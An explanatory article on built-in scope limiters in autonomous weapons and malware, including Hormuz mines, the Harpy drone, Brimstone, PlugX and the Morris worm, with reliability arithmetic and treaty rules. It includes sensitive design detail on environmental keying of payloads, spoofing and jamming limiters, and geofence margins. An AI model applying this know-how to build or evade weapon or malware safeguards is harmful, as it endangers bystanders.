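# Built-in scope limiters for autonomous weapons and cyber payloads

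## What is a built-in scope limiter?

A built-in scope limiter is a mechanism inside a weapon or attack program that restricts where it can act, for how long, or against what. Limiters matter most when the weapon or program keeps working after its operator has stopped controlling it, a problem sea mines have posed for more than a century.

Iran began laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), though Iran's deputy foreign minister, Majid Takht-Ravanchi, denied it. A month later Iran seemed to have lost track of them. Chihi (2026), in *Is Iran unable to locate its mines in the Strait of Hormuz?*, relayed a New York Times report in which US officials said that Iran might lack accurate records of the mines' positions and that currents might have carried some away. Just Security's *Mined and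 Blockaded* describes small boats laying the mines, apparently in the dark and without mapping their locations. In June Iran promised the United States that it would remove the mines, but the deal fell apart and Iran never did. The US Navy and private contractors had cleared the main shipping lane by late August.

The number of mines is still unclear. Axios' *Trump* (2026), which reported the clearance, put it in the dozens for that lane. Three days later, Axios' *That sucker is open* (2026) cited US officials who said that only 11 of more than 200 mine-like objects swept from the lane were actual mines, and that Iran had deployed only a few of those properly. Both figures come from one side in the war. If the lower one is right, the searchers met about seventeen false alarms for every real mine. Iranian drones and missiles were also keeping tankers away, but a timer on the mines that shipowners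 believed in would have given them a date to wait for. Without one, somebody has to search for the mines, and that doesn't always happen. Scott Savitz, a RAND Corporation researcher who works on mine clearing, told PBS that some areas remain uncleared from the Second World War and even the First.

The episode is not over. US forces destroyed an Iranian unmanned vessel on 29 November during an attempt to lay more mines, according to Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz*. By then, Iran's Revolutionary Guards were announcing almost daily that ships had hit mines, but Stickings and Watkins (2026), in *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip*, found that naval experts doubted these claims.

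Software can outlast its operators too. PlugX is a spying program that front companies for China's Ministry of State Security first developed in 2008. In 2020 the hacking group Mustang Panda made it able to copy itself onto USB drives, and it reached more than 170 countries, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*. The French security firm Sekoia thinks the operators probably abandoned their control server because PlugX had spread beyond what they could manage, SecurityWeek reports. In September 2023 Sekoia took over the server's internet address for $7. Between 90,000 and 100,000 addresses were still contacting it every day, and more than 2.5 million did so over six months. (Address counts only roughly indicate the number of machines, since one computer can use several addresses and a whole office can share one.) PlugX had a command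 that made it delete itself, but it kept running when its server stopped responding. The FBI eventually sent that command under nine court warrants and removed the program from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, whose owners were typically unaware of it, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

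### The five kinds

The Hormuz mines and the PlugX worm are both *fielded agents*, meaning weapons or programs that act without moment-to-moment human direction once an operator has released them. In attack software, the *payload* is the part that produces the intended effect, not the part that gains access. Most of the limiters that designers have built into fielded agents fall into five kinds.

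| Limiter | What it measures | Input it depends on | What happens when that input is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Geofence**: a boundary in space that the system checks its own position against | Position | A position signal, usually from satellites; in software, often a network address | The designer has to choose: stop, or continue on an estimate |
| **Expiry date**: a time after which the system must stop acting | Time | A clock | A stopped clock never reaches the date, so the system continues unless a separate fault check halts it |
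| **Target-fingerprint check**: a comparison of what the system observes with stored features of the intended target, made before it acts | Features of the target | A sensor; in software, the settings and attached hardware of the host machine | No match, so normally no action |
| **Self-destruction or self-deactivation**: an automatic mechanism that destroys the system, or loss of function through exhaustion of an essential component | Elapsed time or another trigger; for self-deactivation, nothing, since the component simply runs down | A trigger with its power supply; for self-deactivation, a battery | A dead trigger leaves the weapon live; a dead battery is itself the stop |
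| **Dead-man switch**: a mechanism that stops the system when an expected signal ceases to arrive | Arrival of the signal | A radio or network link | The system stops |

The fourth row combines two mechanisms, self-destruction and self-deactivation, that differ in what they leave behind. The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), a treaty on land mines, defines self-destruction as a mechanism that ensures the munition is destroyed, and self-deactivation as the "irreversible exhaustion of a component", such as a battery. It also defines self-neutralization, in which a mechanism makes the mine inoperable without destroying it. A neutralized or deactivated mine still contains its explosive, and someone who finds it can't easily tell that it no longer works.

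In software, a stronger variant of the target-fingerprint check is *environmental keying*. The author encrypts the payload with a key that the program can compute only from features of the target, so the payload stays scrambled on any other machine. This also hides the target's features, which an analyst could read in the code of an ordinary check. *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage* (Raymond, Conti and colleagues, 2013) surveys the controls in malicious software since 1982 and gives the spying program Gauss, found in 2012, as its example of environmental keying. Security researchers had not managed to decrypt Gauss's payload when the survey came out. The survey also describes limits that fit none of the five rows, such as a plain count. The Melissa email worm of 1999 sent itself to only 50 entries in each victim's address book.

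Every limiter in the table is only as reliable as its input, which an adversary can interfere with in two general ways. *Jamming* blocks a signal, and *spoofing* replaces it with a false one. The last column of the table applies to jamming but not to spoofing, because a spoofed limiter still receives an input and works as designed, but on false information.

### How limiters differ from live supervision

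A person supervising a weapon can also keep it within bounds, and can notice things that no timer or sensor registers, but this requires a working communication link. Raymond and colleagues distinguish between passive and active control of attack software. Under passive control, the program observes its surroundings and acts on logic already in its code, while under active control, an outside decision-maker sends it commands or new code. Some programs combine the two, for example by inspecting the host machine and then, depending on what they find, contacting a server for instructions. Similarly, some naval mines explode whenever preset conditions occur, while controllable mines need an instruction before they arm, as Just Security's *Expert Q&A on Key Law of Naval Warfare Issues* explains.

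Scope limiters are passive. A *kill switch*, which stops the system when a particular signal arrives, is hard to classify because it is built in but does nothing until the signal gets through. Flame, a spying program that researchers identified in 2012, had a kill switch. Its control servers could send a module that wiped it from an infected machine. A kill switch and a dead-man switch may use the same radio, but if the link breaks, the kill switch leaves the system running and the dead-man switch stops it.

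PlugX shows two drawbacks of depending on a link. The deletion command could not reach copies on networks without an internet connection or on unplugged USB drives. An expiry date in the code would have covered those copies too, provided the machine's clock was correct. Other people could also use the link. Aimé and Meslay (2024), the two Sekoia researchers who took over the server's address, point out in *Unplugging PlugX* that although the network of infected machines was considered dead, anyone who owned the server or could intercept its traffic could send the machines arbitrary commands.

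### Overrun and early stop

A limiter can fail by letting the system act outside its bounds (an *overrun*) or by stopping it while it is still within them (an *early stop*). Making one failure rarer usually makes the other more common, as with a geofence.

Suppose position readings are normally distributed around the true position, with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and the system stops whenever a reading falls outside a programmed line. If that line matches the true boundary, a system exactly on the boundary will read as inside half the time. Moving the line 20 metres inward, or two standard deviations, reduces that chance to about 2.3%. However, it also raises the chance that a system 20 metres inside the true boundary, where it is allowed to act, will stop at any given reading from 2.3% to 50%. The move swaps the error rates at those two points, and no placement of the line lowers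 both.

A better sensor reduces both early stops and overruns, but with any given sensor, reducing one increases the other. Timers involve a similar trade-off: a mine that deactivates after a day is useless against a ship that arrives on the second day, while one that stays live for a year is a danger long after the battle. The trade-off also applies to choosing what to do when an input is missing, because stopping causes early stops and continuing causes overruns. The operator picks the setting and bears most of the harm from early stops, but overruns often harm bystanders.

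The Morris worm, released in November 1988, is an early example of this trade made badly. Before copying itself to a machine, the worm checked for an existing copy and left the machine alone if it found one. A check that always held would have made the worm easier to eradicate, so its author, Robert Tappan Morris, had it skip the check at random one time in seven. At that rate, seventy arrivals at an infected machine leave about ten extra copies, each of which looks for more machines. The worm multiplied much faster than Morris had expected and degraded much of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Raymond and colleagues also blame incomplete testing and Morris's poor grasp of how fast the worm could spread.

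### How failures add up

If an operator releases *N* agents, and each has a probability *p* of acting outside its bounds because its limiter failed, the expected number of overruns is *N* × *p*. With 10,000 mines, a 1% failure rate means 100 expected overruns, though that rate may seem low for a single mine. Even at one failure in 10,000, the expected number is one, and if the mines fail independently, the chance of at least one overrun is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about 63%.

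A common cause of failure changes the range of outcomes but not the expected number of overruns. If 10,000 mechanical timers each have a separate 1% chance of a manufacturing fault that causes an overrun, the total will usually be near 100. Copies of a program all contain the same bugs. If there is a 1% chance that the expiry code has a bug that affects every copy, the expected number for 10,000 copies is still 100, but there is a 99% chance of no overruns and a 1% chance of 10,000.

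Designers often add a second limiter as a back-up. Under the 1996 protocol, anti-vehicle mines scattered by aircraft or artillery should have, "to the extent feasible", both a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism and a back-up self-deactivation feature. Suppose, for illustration, that the self-destruct mechanism fails in 5% of mines and the back-up fails in 2%. If the two fail independently, both fail in 5% × 2% = 0.1% of mines, or 1 in 1,000.

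That multiplication is only valid if the failures are independent, and a shared part breaks the assumption. Let *c* be the chance that a shared fault knocks out both limiters, and let *a* and *b* be the chances that each fails by itself when there is no shared fault. Then

P(both fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a* × *b*

If the overall failure rates stay at 5% and 2%, but 1 percentage point of each comes from a clock that both limiters use, the chance that both fail rises to about 1.04%. Then 104 mines in 10,000 stay live instead of 10, and the clock accounts for 100 of them. Testing each limiter separately would not reveal this, because the separate rates have not changed.

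A shared power source can do the same damage, depending on what else needs the power. One battery might feed both a self-destruct timer and a kill-switch receiver in a mine whose contact fuze needs no electricity. When that battery dies, both limiters fail and the mine still works. If the mine cannot fire without the battery, a dead battery disables the mine along with its self-destruct mechanism, which is why self-deactivation is attractive as a back-up.

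### Hague Convention VIII

A century before governments began to debate rules for autonomous weapons, a treaty required limiters in weapons that nobody steered. Mines around Port Arthur in the Russo-Japanese War had drawn the world's attention to the subject, and the 1907 Hague conference was the first international conference to take it up, according to *The Use of Submarine Mines and Torpedoes in Time of War* (1908).

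Article I of the resulting convention, as published by the U.S. State Department, prohibits three things. States may not lay unanchored automatic contact mines unless the mines are designed to become safe within an hour of the minelayer losing control of them. They may not lay anchored contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose from their moorings, or use torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their mark. The convention lets navies decide how to engineer these limits. In modern terms, the rule for unanchored mines combines a dead-man switch with an expiry date, because the hour begins when the minelayer loses control. The rule for anchored mines works as a crude geofence, with the mooring in place of a position signal.

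The convention also leaves states a good deal of room. States that did not yet own such mines promised in Article VI to convert their stock "as soon as possible", with no deadline. Under Article VII the convention applies only if every belligerent in a war is a party to it. The Dutch government's treaty register, Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, does not list Russia, one of the two belligerents at Port Arthur, as a party. The Dominican Republic and Siam made reservations to the one-hour rule. The Ottoman delegation, which shared the operator's worry about early stops, declined any commitment to improvements "not yet universally known" and refused to accept limits on how it might defend the Dardanelles and the Bosphorus.

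Iran signed the convention in 1907 but never ratified it, so it does not apply to the Hormuz mines as a treaty. The experts in Just Security's Q&A say that its provisions, including the one-hour rule, now generally count as customary law, which binds every state. But the convention's wording covers mines that explode on contact, and many modern mines are instead triggered by a ship's magnetic field, its sound or the change in water pressure as it passes.

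## How do limiters in weapons work?

The Hague rules relied on mechanical devices such as moorings to limit mines. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target, and most of its limits are data that a crew loads before launch. Operators steer most such weapons by radio. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found only four operational models that could find and attack a target without human involvement after launch. All four were Israeli, and the oldest was the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) builds to destroy air-defence radars.

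### A Harpy from launch to end of flight

Before launch, the crew in a ground control station programs each Harpy drone with waypoints that lead to a patrol area and tests its radar seeker against a simulator, according to Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*. A rocket then launches the drone from its canister, and it flies the route by itself. The patrol area is the weapon's geofence. SIPRI describes it as the area in which the weapon is allowed to engage, and *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) quotes an earlier IAI web page that called it a "pre-defined 'Loitering Area'".

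The target-fingerprint check comes next. When the seeker picks up a radar, the drone's computer compares the signal with a library of hostile emitters. If it finds a match, the drone dives almost vertically and explodes just above the antenna. The check covers only the signal, so whoever chose the area had to judge hours earlier who might be near the antenna.

According to SIPRI, the Harpy's seeker switches on when the drone reaches its area, but Defense Update describes it as searching constantly along and across the flight track. This difference matters for the geofence because a seeker that is on during the approach could start an attack before the drone reaches the area, unless a separate position check blocked it. Neither source makes clear whether the Harpy has such a check.

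If the radar goes silent during the dive, the drone can automatically break off and resume loitering. An operator needs a communications link to order an abort, and SIPRI lists the original Harpy as operating in complete autonomy. Its successors, the Harop and the Harpy NG, also have a supervised mode. An operator can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact, then order the weapon to destroy itself, resume loitering or, in some cases, fly home. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) found that makers advertise most existing loitering munitions as having operator approval and an abort function. It also says it's unclear whether anyone has fielded weapons like the Harpy in autonomous mode.

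A Harpy that finds no radar destroys itself over a designated area. According to Ynetnews' *The missile that looks like a UAV*, the Harpy NG can fly for about nine hours at 120 km/h, and if its main target is missing, it attacks a secondary one or crashes in a predetermined area. So a missing main target does not always prevent an attack. A crash is a weaker safeguard than self-destruction because the 15 kg of explosives might survive it. Both rely on set coordinates, so a navigation error moves the explosion or crash somewhere else.

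Most of this comes from the trade press and researchers. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), the maker's current brochure, calls the weapon "fully autonomous and independent" and mentions neither a loitering area nor self-destruction. IAI's current product page doesn't mention them either. This is weak evidence that the limits have changed, since a manufacturer has little reason to dwell on them in sales material, but it means the public description relies on older sources.

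### Search limits in Brimstone

The evidence is firmer for Brimstone, a British anti-armour missile, because it comes from an officer whose squadron used the missile. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006) lists the data for an attack: the target's position, the points at which the missile starts and stops searching, a self-destruct point and an attack mode. According to Army Technology, the delayed start lets the missile pass safely over friendly troops. The self-destruct point is separate because a missile that has stopped searching still has a live warhead and is moving faster than sound.

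Brimstone's fingerprint check uses radar images. The missile looks for armoured vehicles and reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings. Norway's Naval Strike Missile has a finer check. Operators turn photographs of ships into three-dimensional infrared models that the missile can use to recognise a ship's class. According to SIPRI, the missile's maker, Kongsberg, estimates that the probability of an accidental attack on a civilian ship is close to zero. With either missile, the operator has to judge before launch whether friendly forces or civilians might be inside the search area.

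In its 2005 trials, the RAF fired 22 Brimstone missiles and scored 21 hits. This is good evidence about the seeker but almost none about the self-destruct mechanism. A missile that hits its target does not self-destruct, so at most one of the 22 could have tested that mechanism.

In May 2008 the RAF issued an urgent requirement for a new Brimstone seeker that would let a person guide the missile, rather than relying on preset limits alone, to reduce the risk of collateral damage. MBDA's datasheet, *BRIMSTONE* (2023), lists laser guidance alongside the original fire-and-forget mode. Like IAI's brochure, it doesn't mention search areas or self-destruction.

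### The geofence as a calculation

A geofence program usually stores its boundary as a list of the corner points of a polygon. To check whether the weapon is inside, the program can draw a line outwards from the weapon's position and count the edges it crosses. The weapon is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even.

The harder part is reacting early enough, because an aircraft can't stop dead at a line. Suppose a drone flies straight at the boundary at 50 m/s. Its position estimate may be wrong by 30 metres, one second passes between the measurement and the start of the turn, and its turning radius is 150 metres. A drone that turns through a right angle moves forward by one turning radius before it is flying parallel to the boundary. The distance at which it has to react is therefore

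margin = position error + speed × delay + turning radius = 30 + 50 × 1 + 150 = 230 metres

This is the minimum margin in still air. A 10 m/s wind blowing towards the boundary raises it to about 290 metres, because it carries the drone along during both the delay and the turn. Speed matters even more, because the turning radius grows with the square of the speed for the same sideways acceleration. At 100 m/s, the radius would be 600 metres and the margin 730 metres.

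If the 30 metres is a standard deviation rather than a worst case, the true error towards the boundary will exceed it about 16% of the time. Allowing for three standard deviations raises the still-air margin at 50 m/s to 290 metres.

The margin takes up part of the area in which the weapon is allowed to act. In a square search area two kilometres on a side, a 230-metre margin leaves about 59% of the square where the drone can fly in any direction without turning back. In a one-kilometre square, it leaves 29%. A commander who finds this too restrictive can shrink the margin and accept more overruns, or draw a larger square, which puts more people inside it.

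### Without satellite navigation

When a weapon loses its satellite signal, it can fall back on inertial navigation, which works out position from the weapon's own measured acceleration. The computer adds up acceleration over time to get speed, then adds up speed to get distance. A small constant error in the accelerometer, called a bias, therefore accumulates twice. After a time *t*, a bias *b* has produced a speed error of *bt* and a position error of about

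½ × *b* × *t*²

An accelerometer bias of 0.001 g, or about 0.0098 m/s², causes a position error of roughly 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten, because the error grows with the square of time. Brimstone uses inertial navigation for the middle of its flight. A missile at supersonic speed travels at least 20 kilometres in a minute, so an 18-metre error may be tolerable. A munition that loiters for hours can't rely on inertial navigation with this much bias.

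The formula is simplified to motion along one axis. Real systems have three accelerometers and three gyroscopes, and a gyroscope error tilts the computed vertical, so part of gravity registers as movement. On flights much longer than ten minutes, the Earth's curvature also matters, because it makes the error from a constant accelerometer bias swing back and forth over about 84 minutes instead of growing forever. For a nine-hour flight, the simple formula would give an error of more than 5,000 kilometres, several times the distance a Harpy NG can fly.

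The drift estimate is accurate enough over a few minutes to show what happens to the geofence. With the same bias, drift alone exceeds the 30-metre allowance after about 78 seconds. A careful designer would widen the margin as the drift grows, shrinking the usable area towards its centre. In the two-kilometre square, the margin reaches the centre after six to seven minutes. From then on, no position guarantees that the drone can turn in time, so the geofence has in effect become a time limit and the weapon has to stop. A design that ignores the drift would continue to treat the drone as inside the square long after it might have left. A spoofed signal is worse, because nothing prompts the computer to start widening the margin.

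### Fuel, timers and batteries

Fuel limits how far a weapon can fly, even if its software fails. A Harpy NG can fly for nine hours at 120 km/h, which is 1,080 kilometres in still air, and no programming error can take it farther. But this limit is very loose, since Watts and Bode list the Harpy's range as 200 kilometres. Running out of fuel also brings the aircraft down wherever it is, without making the warhead safe.

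A mine has no fuel to run out, so its designer has to build in a limit on how long it stays live. The usual active method is a timer. The clock has to run, the counter has to reach its set value, a switch has to close, the battery has to deliver enough current, and the detonator has to set off the charge. If each of these five steps works 99% of the time and they fail independently, about one mine in twenty stays live.

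Battery exhaustion is a more dependable way to disable a mine than a self-destruct circuit because it doesn't require any other part to work. A mine with an electrical fuze needs power to explode, and its battery runs down on its own. Corrosion, a cracked circuit board or a stuck switch can stop a self-destruct charge from firing, but none of them can recharge the battery. Many such faults also drain the battery sooner or break the mine's firing circuit.

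The method works only if the fuze needs power to fire and no capacitor or second cell has enough energy left to fire it. The circuit must also keep drawing current, because a battery disconnected by a broken wire could keep its charge for years and power the fuze again if someone moved the mine.

The date on which the battery runs out is also imprecise. A battery that holds 2,400 milliampere-hours should power a circuit that draws one milliampere for 2,400 hours, or 100 days. But if capacity varies by 20% either way, individual mines will go dead anywhere between day 80 and day 120. A designer who wants every mine dead by day 100 has to fit a smaller battery, and some mines will then fail as early as day 67. Temperature shifts these dates further. A timer can be accurate to the minute, so it is the better tool for a commander who plans to cross the minefield on a particular morning, with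 the battery as the back-up.

### When the link drops

A supervised weapon, unlike a fully autonomous Harpy, needs a rule for what to do if it loses contact with its operator. Its designer can program it to return, loiter, continue its mission or self-destruct.

Returning after losing the link suits a reconnaissance drone that can land. A munition that turns back brings an armed warhead towards its own side, and SIPRI notes that most loitering munitions can't be recovered. Loitering gives the link time to come back but uses up fuel, so the weapon still needs a rule for what to do if the link is still down when fuel runs low.

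If a weapon continues its attack after losing its radio link, nobody can supervise or abort the strike, even if a bus has pulled up beside the truck the operator approved as a target. Armies still have a reason to want this rule, because an enemy can't stop such a weapon by jamming the link. If weapons instead self-destruct when they lose the link, an enemy with a jammer could destroy every weapon in range, and the fragments would fall on anyone underneath.

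Switching off is another option for some systems. Israel's Trophy protects armoured vehicles by firing at incoming anti-tank missiles. Published details suggest that, on an unmanned vehicle, it shuts down if communication with the remote operator fails. This keeps people nearby safe from its projectiles but leaves the vehicle without its protection.

Whatever the response, the designer also has to decide how long contact must be lost before the weapon reacts. Suppose contact drops at random about once an hour, for two seconds on average, with short gaps more common than long ones (an exponential distribution). If the weapon reacts after two seconds, about 37% of the gaps will trigger the rule, and a nine-hour flight has a 96% chance of at least one needless stop. Waiting ten seconds cuts that chance to about 6%, but at 50 m/s the weapon flies 500 metres without supervision before it reacts,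 instead of 100.

A drone limiter in a British patent record, *System and apparatus for assured Limitation of flight operations* (Carroll and Allsopp, 2024), combines several of these mechanisms. Its dead-man switch outputs "SAFE" only while an assured signal keeps arriving. A remote termination module serves as the kill switch and outputs "SAFE" until a termination message arrives. The design also includes geofences for position and altitude, which need no link to the operator.

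### Limiters outside the autopilot

On 2 August 2010 an MQ-8 Fire Scout, a US Navy unmanned helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and flew into the protected airspace around Washington. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues cite this in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* as a well-known example of what a geofence has to prevent. They point out that commercial drones usually run the geofence on the same processor and with the same sensors as the autopilot, so if the autopilot fails, the geofence fails too. Stevens and Atkins (2016) also separate the geofence from the autopilot in *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System*.

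NASA's answer is Safeguard, a separate unit for small and midsize drones that Young, Dill and colleagues, in *SAFEGUARD*, describe in detail. It does much less than an autopilot, which makes it easier to verify. Before the flight, the operator loads one area where the drone must stay and any number of areas it must avoid. Safeguard then draws three lines for each area:

- The hard boundary is the limit that the drone must never cross.
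- The terminate boundary lies inside it, at the greatest distance the drone could still travel after losing power. Crossing this line triggers a separate mechanism that cuts the motors or opens a parachute.
- The warning boundary lies farther in again, at a distance the operator can adjust. Crossing it sends a signal to the autopilot or pilot, who can still turn the drone around.

(For an area that the drone must avoid, the two buffers lie on the outside.)

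The size of the buffer depends on how far a drone travels after it loses power. Ignoring air resistance, an object that loses power at a height *h* while flying level at a speed *v* lands *v* × √(2*h*/*g*) away, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A small drone flying at 15 m/s at a height of 120 metres would land about 74 metres ahead. Safeguard recalculates its buffers as the drone's motion changes.

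The same method would be awkward for a loitering munition such as the Harpy NG, which has wings and could glide much farther than the formula predicts. For its reported altitude of 15,000 feet, the formula gives a fall of half a minute and a landing point about a kilometre ahead. To prevent a longer glide, the limiter would have to force the munition into a dive or break it up, and then deal with the warhead.

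NASA also wanted a second source of position, because satellite signals can fail for the autopilot and the limiter together. The prototype used a network of small ground transmitters, which an army can hardly set up in enemy territory. Other parts of the design would carry over to weapons more easily. Safeguard checks each boundary by two different methods, including the edge-counting test. The team used formal methods, which prove mathematically that an algorithm meets its specification, and found awkward boundary shapes that ordinary tests might have missed. They ran many of the failure cases in simulation to avoid crashing large numbers of drones.

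### Flight termination in rockets

Rockets have the strictest reliability requirements for a built-in stop. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, defines a flight safety system as one that limits hazards to the public by bringing a flight to a controlled end. The system may break up the vehicle or just cut its thrust. Traditionally, an officer on the ground sends the command, which makes the system a kill switch. NASA's Kennedy Space Center and the company Sagrad helped to build a self-contained version, according to Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*. This version compares sensor data with limits set for the mission and ends the flight by itself. Development took four years and hundreds of mandatory tests.

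The US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required a predicted reliability of 0.999 at a 95% confidence level. This means the system should fail no more than once in 1,000 uses, and the evidence must be strong enough that a worse system would have had at most a 5% chance of producing it. Tests alone would need 2,995 successes in a row, because 0.999 to the power of 2,995 is just under 0.05. Destroying about 3,000 rockets to test safety equipment would be impractical, so the regulation instead required a statistically valid model built up from the parts, which also had to account for storage, transport, handling, maintenance and the operating environment.

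Duplication makes the target easier to reach. Two identical systems that each work 97% of the time will both fail in 0.09% of cases, if they fail independently. Showing 97% reliability with the same confidence takes only 99 successes in a row. But a shared fault with a probability of 0.1% would use up the whole allowed failure rate by itself, so the regulation also required an analysis of single points of failure.

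The rules now distinguish between "highly reliable" and "reduced reliability" flight safety systems, with separate requirements for each (Federal Register notice, 2025).

A munition's self-destruct mechanism is harder to design in some ways, because it may have to work after years in a canister and armies buy the weapons in bulk. A Harpy battery can launch up to 54 drones. If none of them found a target, mechanisms that met the rocket standard would leave an average of 0.05 unexploded drones on the ground, compared with nearly three for mechanisms that worked 95% of the time.

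## How often do weapon limiters fail when nobody interferes?

Land mines also have a reliability standard, though it is much looser than the one for rockets. It comes from *Amended Protocol II* (1996), the land-mine protocol of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The protocol's Technical Annex allows at most 10% of activated anti-personnel mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that at most one activated mine in 1,000 still functions after 120 days. These limits cover mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, and hand-laid mines outside marked and guarded areas.

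For every 10,000 mines, the annex permits up to 1,000 unexploded mines after a month and up to 10 live ones after four months. If 1,000 are left unexploded, the back-up has to disable at least 990 of them. Its overall failure rate can therefore be at most 1% if the two mechanisms fail independently, and must be lower if a hard landing can damage both.

The annex requires states to design and build mines to these rates, but it doesn't specify how many mines to test or on what kind of ground. Neither percentage includes mines that never activate. Anti-vehicle mines have no numerical limit. Clearance teams still have to remove the 990 mines that the back-up disables.

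### US scatterable mines in Kuwait

US forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. Most such mines can be set to self-destruct after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. According to the Pentagon, 99.99% of them self-destruct. At that rate, about 12 of the Gulf War mines would have failed to do so. The Pentagon also says the battery back-up is more than 99.999% reliable.

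GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, compares that claim with a count from the battlefield. Kuwait had hired an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), to clear one of seven sectors, covering about 3,100 square kilometres. CMS reported finding 1,977 US scatterable mines there that had not self-destructed. About 150 of its more than 500 employees were retired US military bomb-disposal experts. Kuwait paid by the area cleared, so the company would have earned nothing extra by inflating its count. The Pentagon's project manager for mines visited the operation and thought its records were thorough and accurate.

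In its reply to GAO's draft, the US Department of Defense called the CMS data unreliable. CMS had reported 746 duds of one type, an artillery-fired anti-tank mine called RAAM, although US forces said they had fired only 432. GAO could not resolve this serious discrepancy. But even without any RAAMs, 1,231 duds remain, about a hundred times the number expected for the entire war at the Pentagon's rate of one dud in 10,000 mines. Misidentification would have to explain 99% of them for that rate to be correct. Some Pentagon experts suggested instead that US forces had used many thousands more mines than they recorded. But at the Pentagon's rate, 1,231 duds would require more than 12 million mines, and US forces took only 2.2 million to the region.

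Even if the other six sectors and Iraq had no duds, which is hard to believe, the 1,231 mines would be about 1% of the 118,000. The Army's 1998 field manual put the share that fails to self-destruct at 2% to 5%, which would be 2,360 to 5,900 of these mines. The count from Kuwait fits that range much better than it fits a total of 12 duds.

The Pentagon's evidence for its figure came from 14 years of tests at a proving ground, where it tested nearly 67,000 mines and found no live ones afterwards. With 95% confidence, that result puts the true failure rate for mines on that ground below about one in 22,000. However, the tests measured the timer and the battery together. If a mine failed to explode but its battery then ran down, the Pentagon counted it as a success. CMS counted every mine it found, including any with dead batteries, so it would have counted the same mine as a dud.

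Army manuals also warn that sand, slopes, vegetation, snow and hard surfaces make these mines less reliable, and between 5% and 15% of them come to rest on their edges. A later Army study, in 2000, reported dud rates above 7% for RAAMs with short-duration fuzes and above 10% for those with long-duration fuzes.

It's harder to say how dangerous the mines in Kuwait were. CMS treated them as hazardous. Some of its staff said that mines they took to be air-dropped Gators had exploded with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war. The batteries should have been dead for months by then, and they guessed that the desert heat was responsible. In a separate Gator test, one anti-tank mine did not explode when triggered, but activated when someone picked it up and shook it.

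These mines also stop early, partly by design. Each one checks its own circuits after arming, and about 0.5% fail the check and destroy themselves at once, which would have been roughly 590 mines in the Gulf. Mines on the four-hour setting begin to explode after 3 hours and 12 minutes, so a commander loses part of the minefield for the last 48 minutes, but it is more likely to be clear on time. In a test of 564 mines from another system, Volcano, six exploded early and 24 never armed, while one exploded late and one was left as a hazardous dud.

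A working timer is of little use to troops who don't know when it started. According to an Army review, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and US units later found themselves driving through the minefields. The services attributed none of their own casualties to US mines but could not identify the type of mine or munition that caused 142 casualties.

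### M85 bomblets in Lebanon

Most field counts of duds can't give a failure rate because nobody knows how many weapons the army fired. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) worked out the number fired for the Israeli artillery bomblet of the same name. A shell releases 49 M85s above the target, and each should explode on impact. If one doesn't, a slow-burning charge should set it off 15 seconds after it arms. Manufacturers and several armies claimed a failure rate below 1%. British commanders, who used M85s in Iraq in 2003, assumed 0.74%.

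After the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah, the researchers had teams search strike sites in southern Lebanon, on and below the surface. They used the empty shells and base parts to estimate how many shells had opened normally, then multiplied by 49. Three sites gave numbers reliable enough to calculate a failure rate.

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Reported failure rate |
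|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | At most 4 | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

In total, 42 of the 392 bomblets were duds, or 10.7%. A 1% failure rate would have produced about four. The gap is too large to be chance, but the choice of sites might explain some of it. The researchers learned of the sites because someone had found unexploded bomblets there, so their sample would have missed any strike that left no duds. At another site, the Mines Advisory Group, a clearance charity, estimated a failure rate of only 1.5% to 3%, though it expected a full search to find more duds.

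The researchers also left out shells that had failed to open or had opened too close to the ground, because those failures were not the bomblet's fault. This lowered their rates. At CBU 601 Alpha, three such shells left 43 duds from 147 bomblets, or 29%. It makes no difference to a farmer which part failed. In April 2007 a woman in the village of Aynata died when she disturbed a buried M85 in her garden.

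A Norwegian trial in 2006 helps to explain why the self-destruct mechanism prevented so few duds. Of 9,408 M85s fired onto hard, flat gravel, 104 became duds, a rate of 1.11%. The impact fuze worked so well on this surface that only 35 properly armed bomblets needed the self-destruct mechanism. It worked in 26 of them and failed in nine. The other 95 duds had not armed properly, so they couldn't self-destruct. Without the mechanism there would have been 130 duds, so it prevented only a fifth of them.

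If the two systems had failed independently, the result would have been much better. The impact system left 1.38% of the bomblets unexploded, and the self-destruct mechanism failed in 26% of the cases that tested it. Multiplying the two gives 0.36%, or about 34 duds. There were three times as many because both systems depend on the same arming sequence. They also share a detonator. King and colleagues count at least 20 things that can go wrong during arming, many of them the result of the shell's spin, which can throw the bomblets against each other or bend small parts. (The 26% comes from only 35 bomblets, so the true figure could easily be 15% or 40%.)

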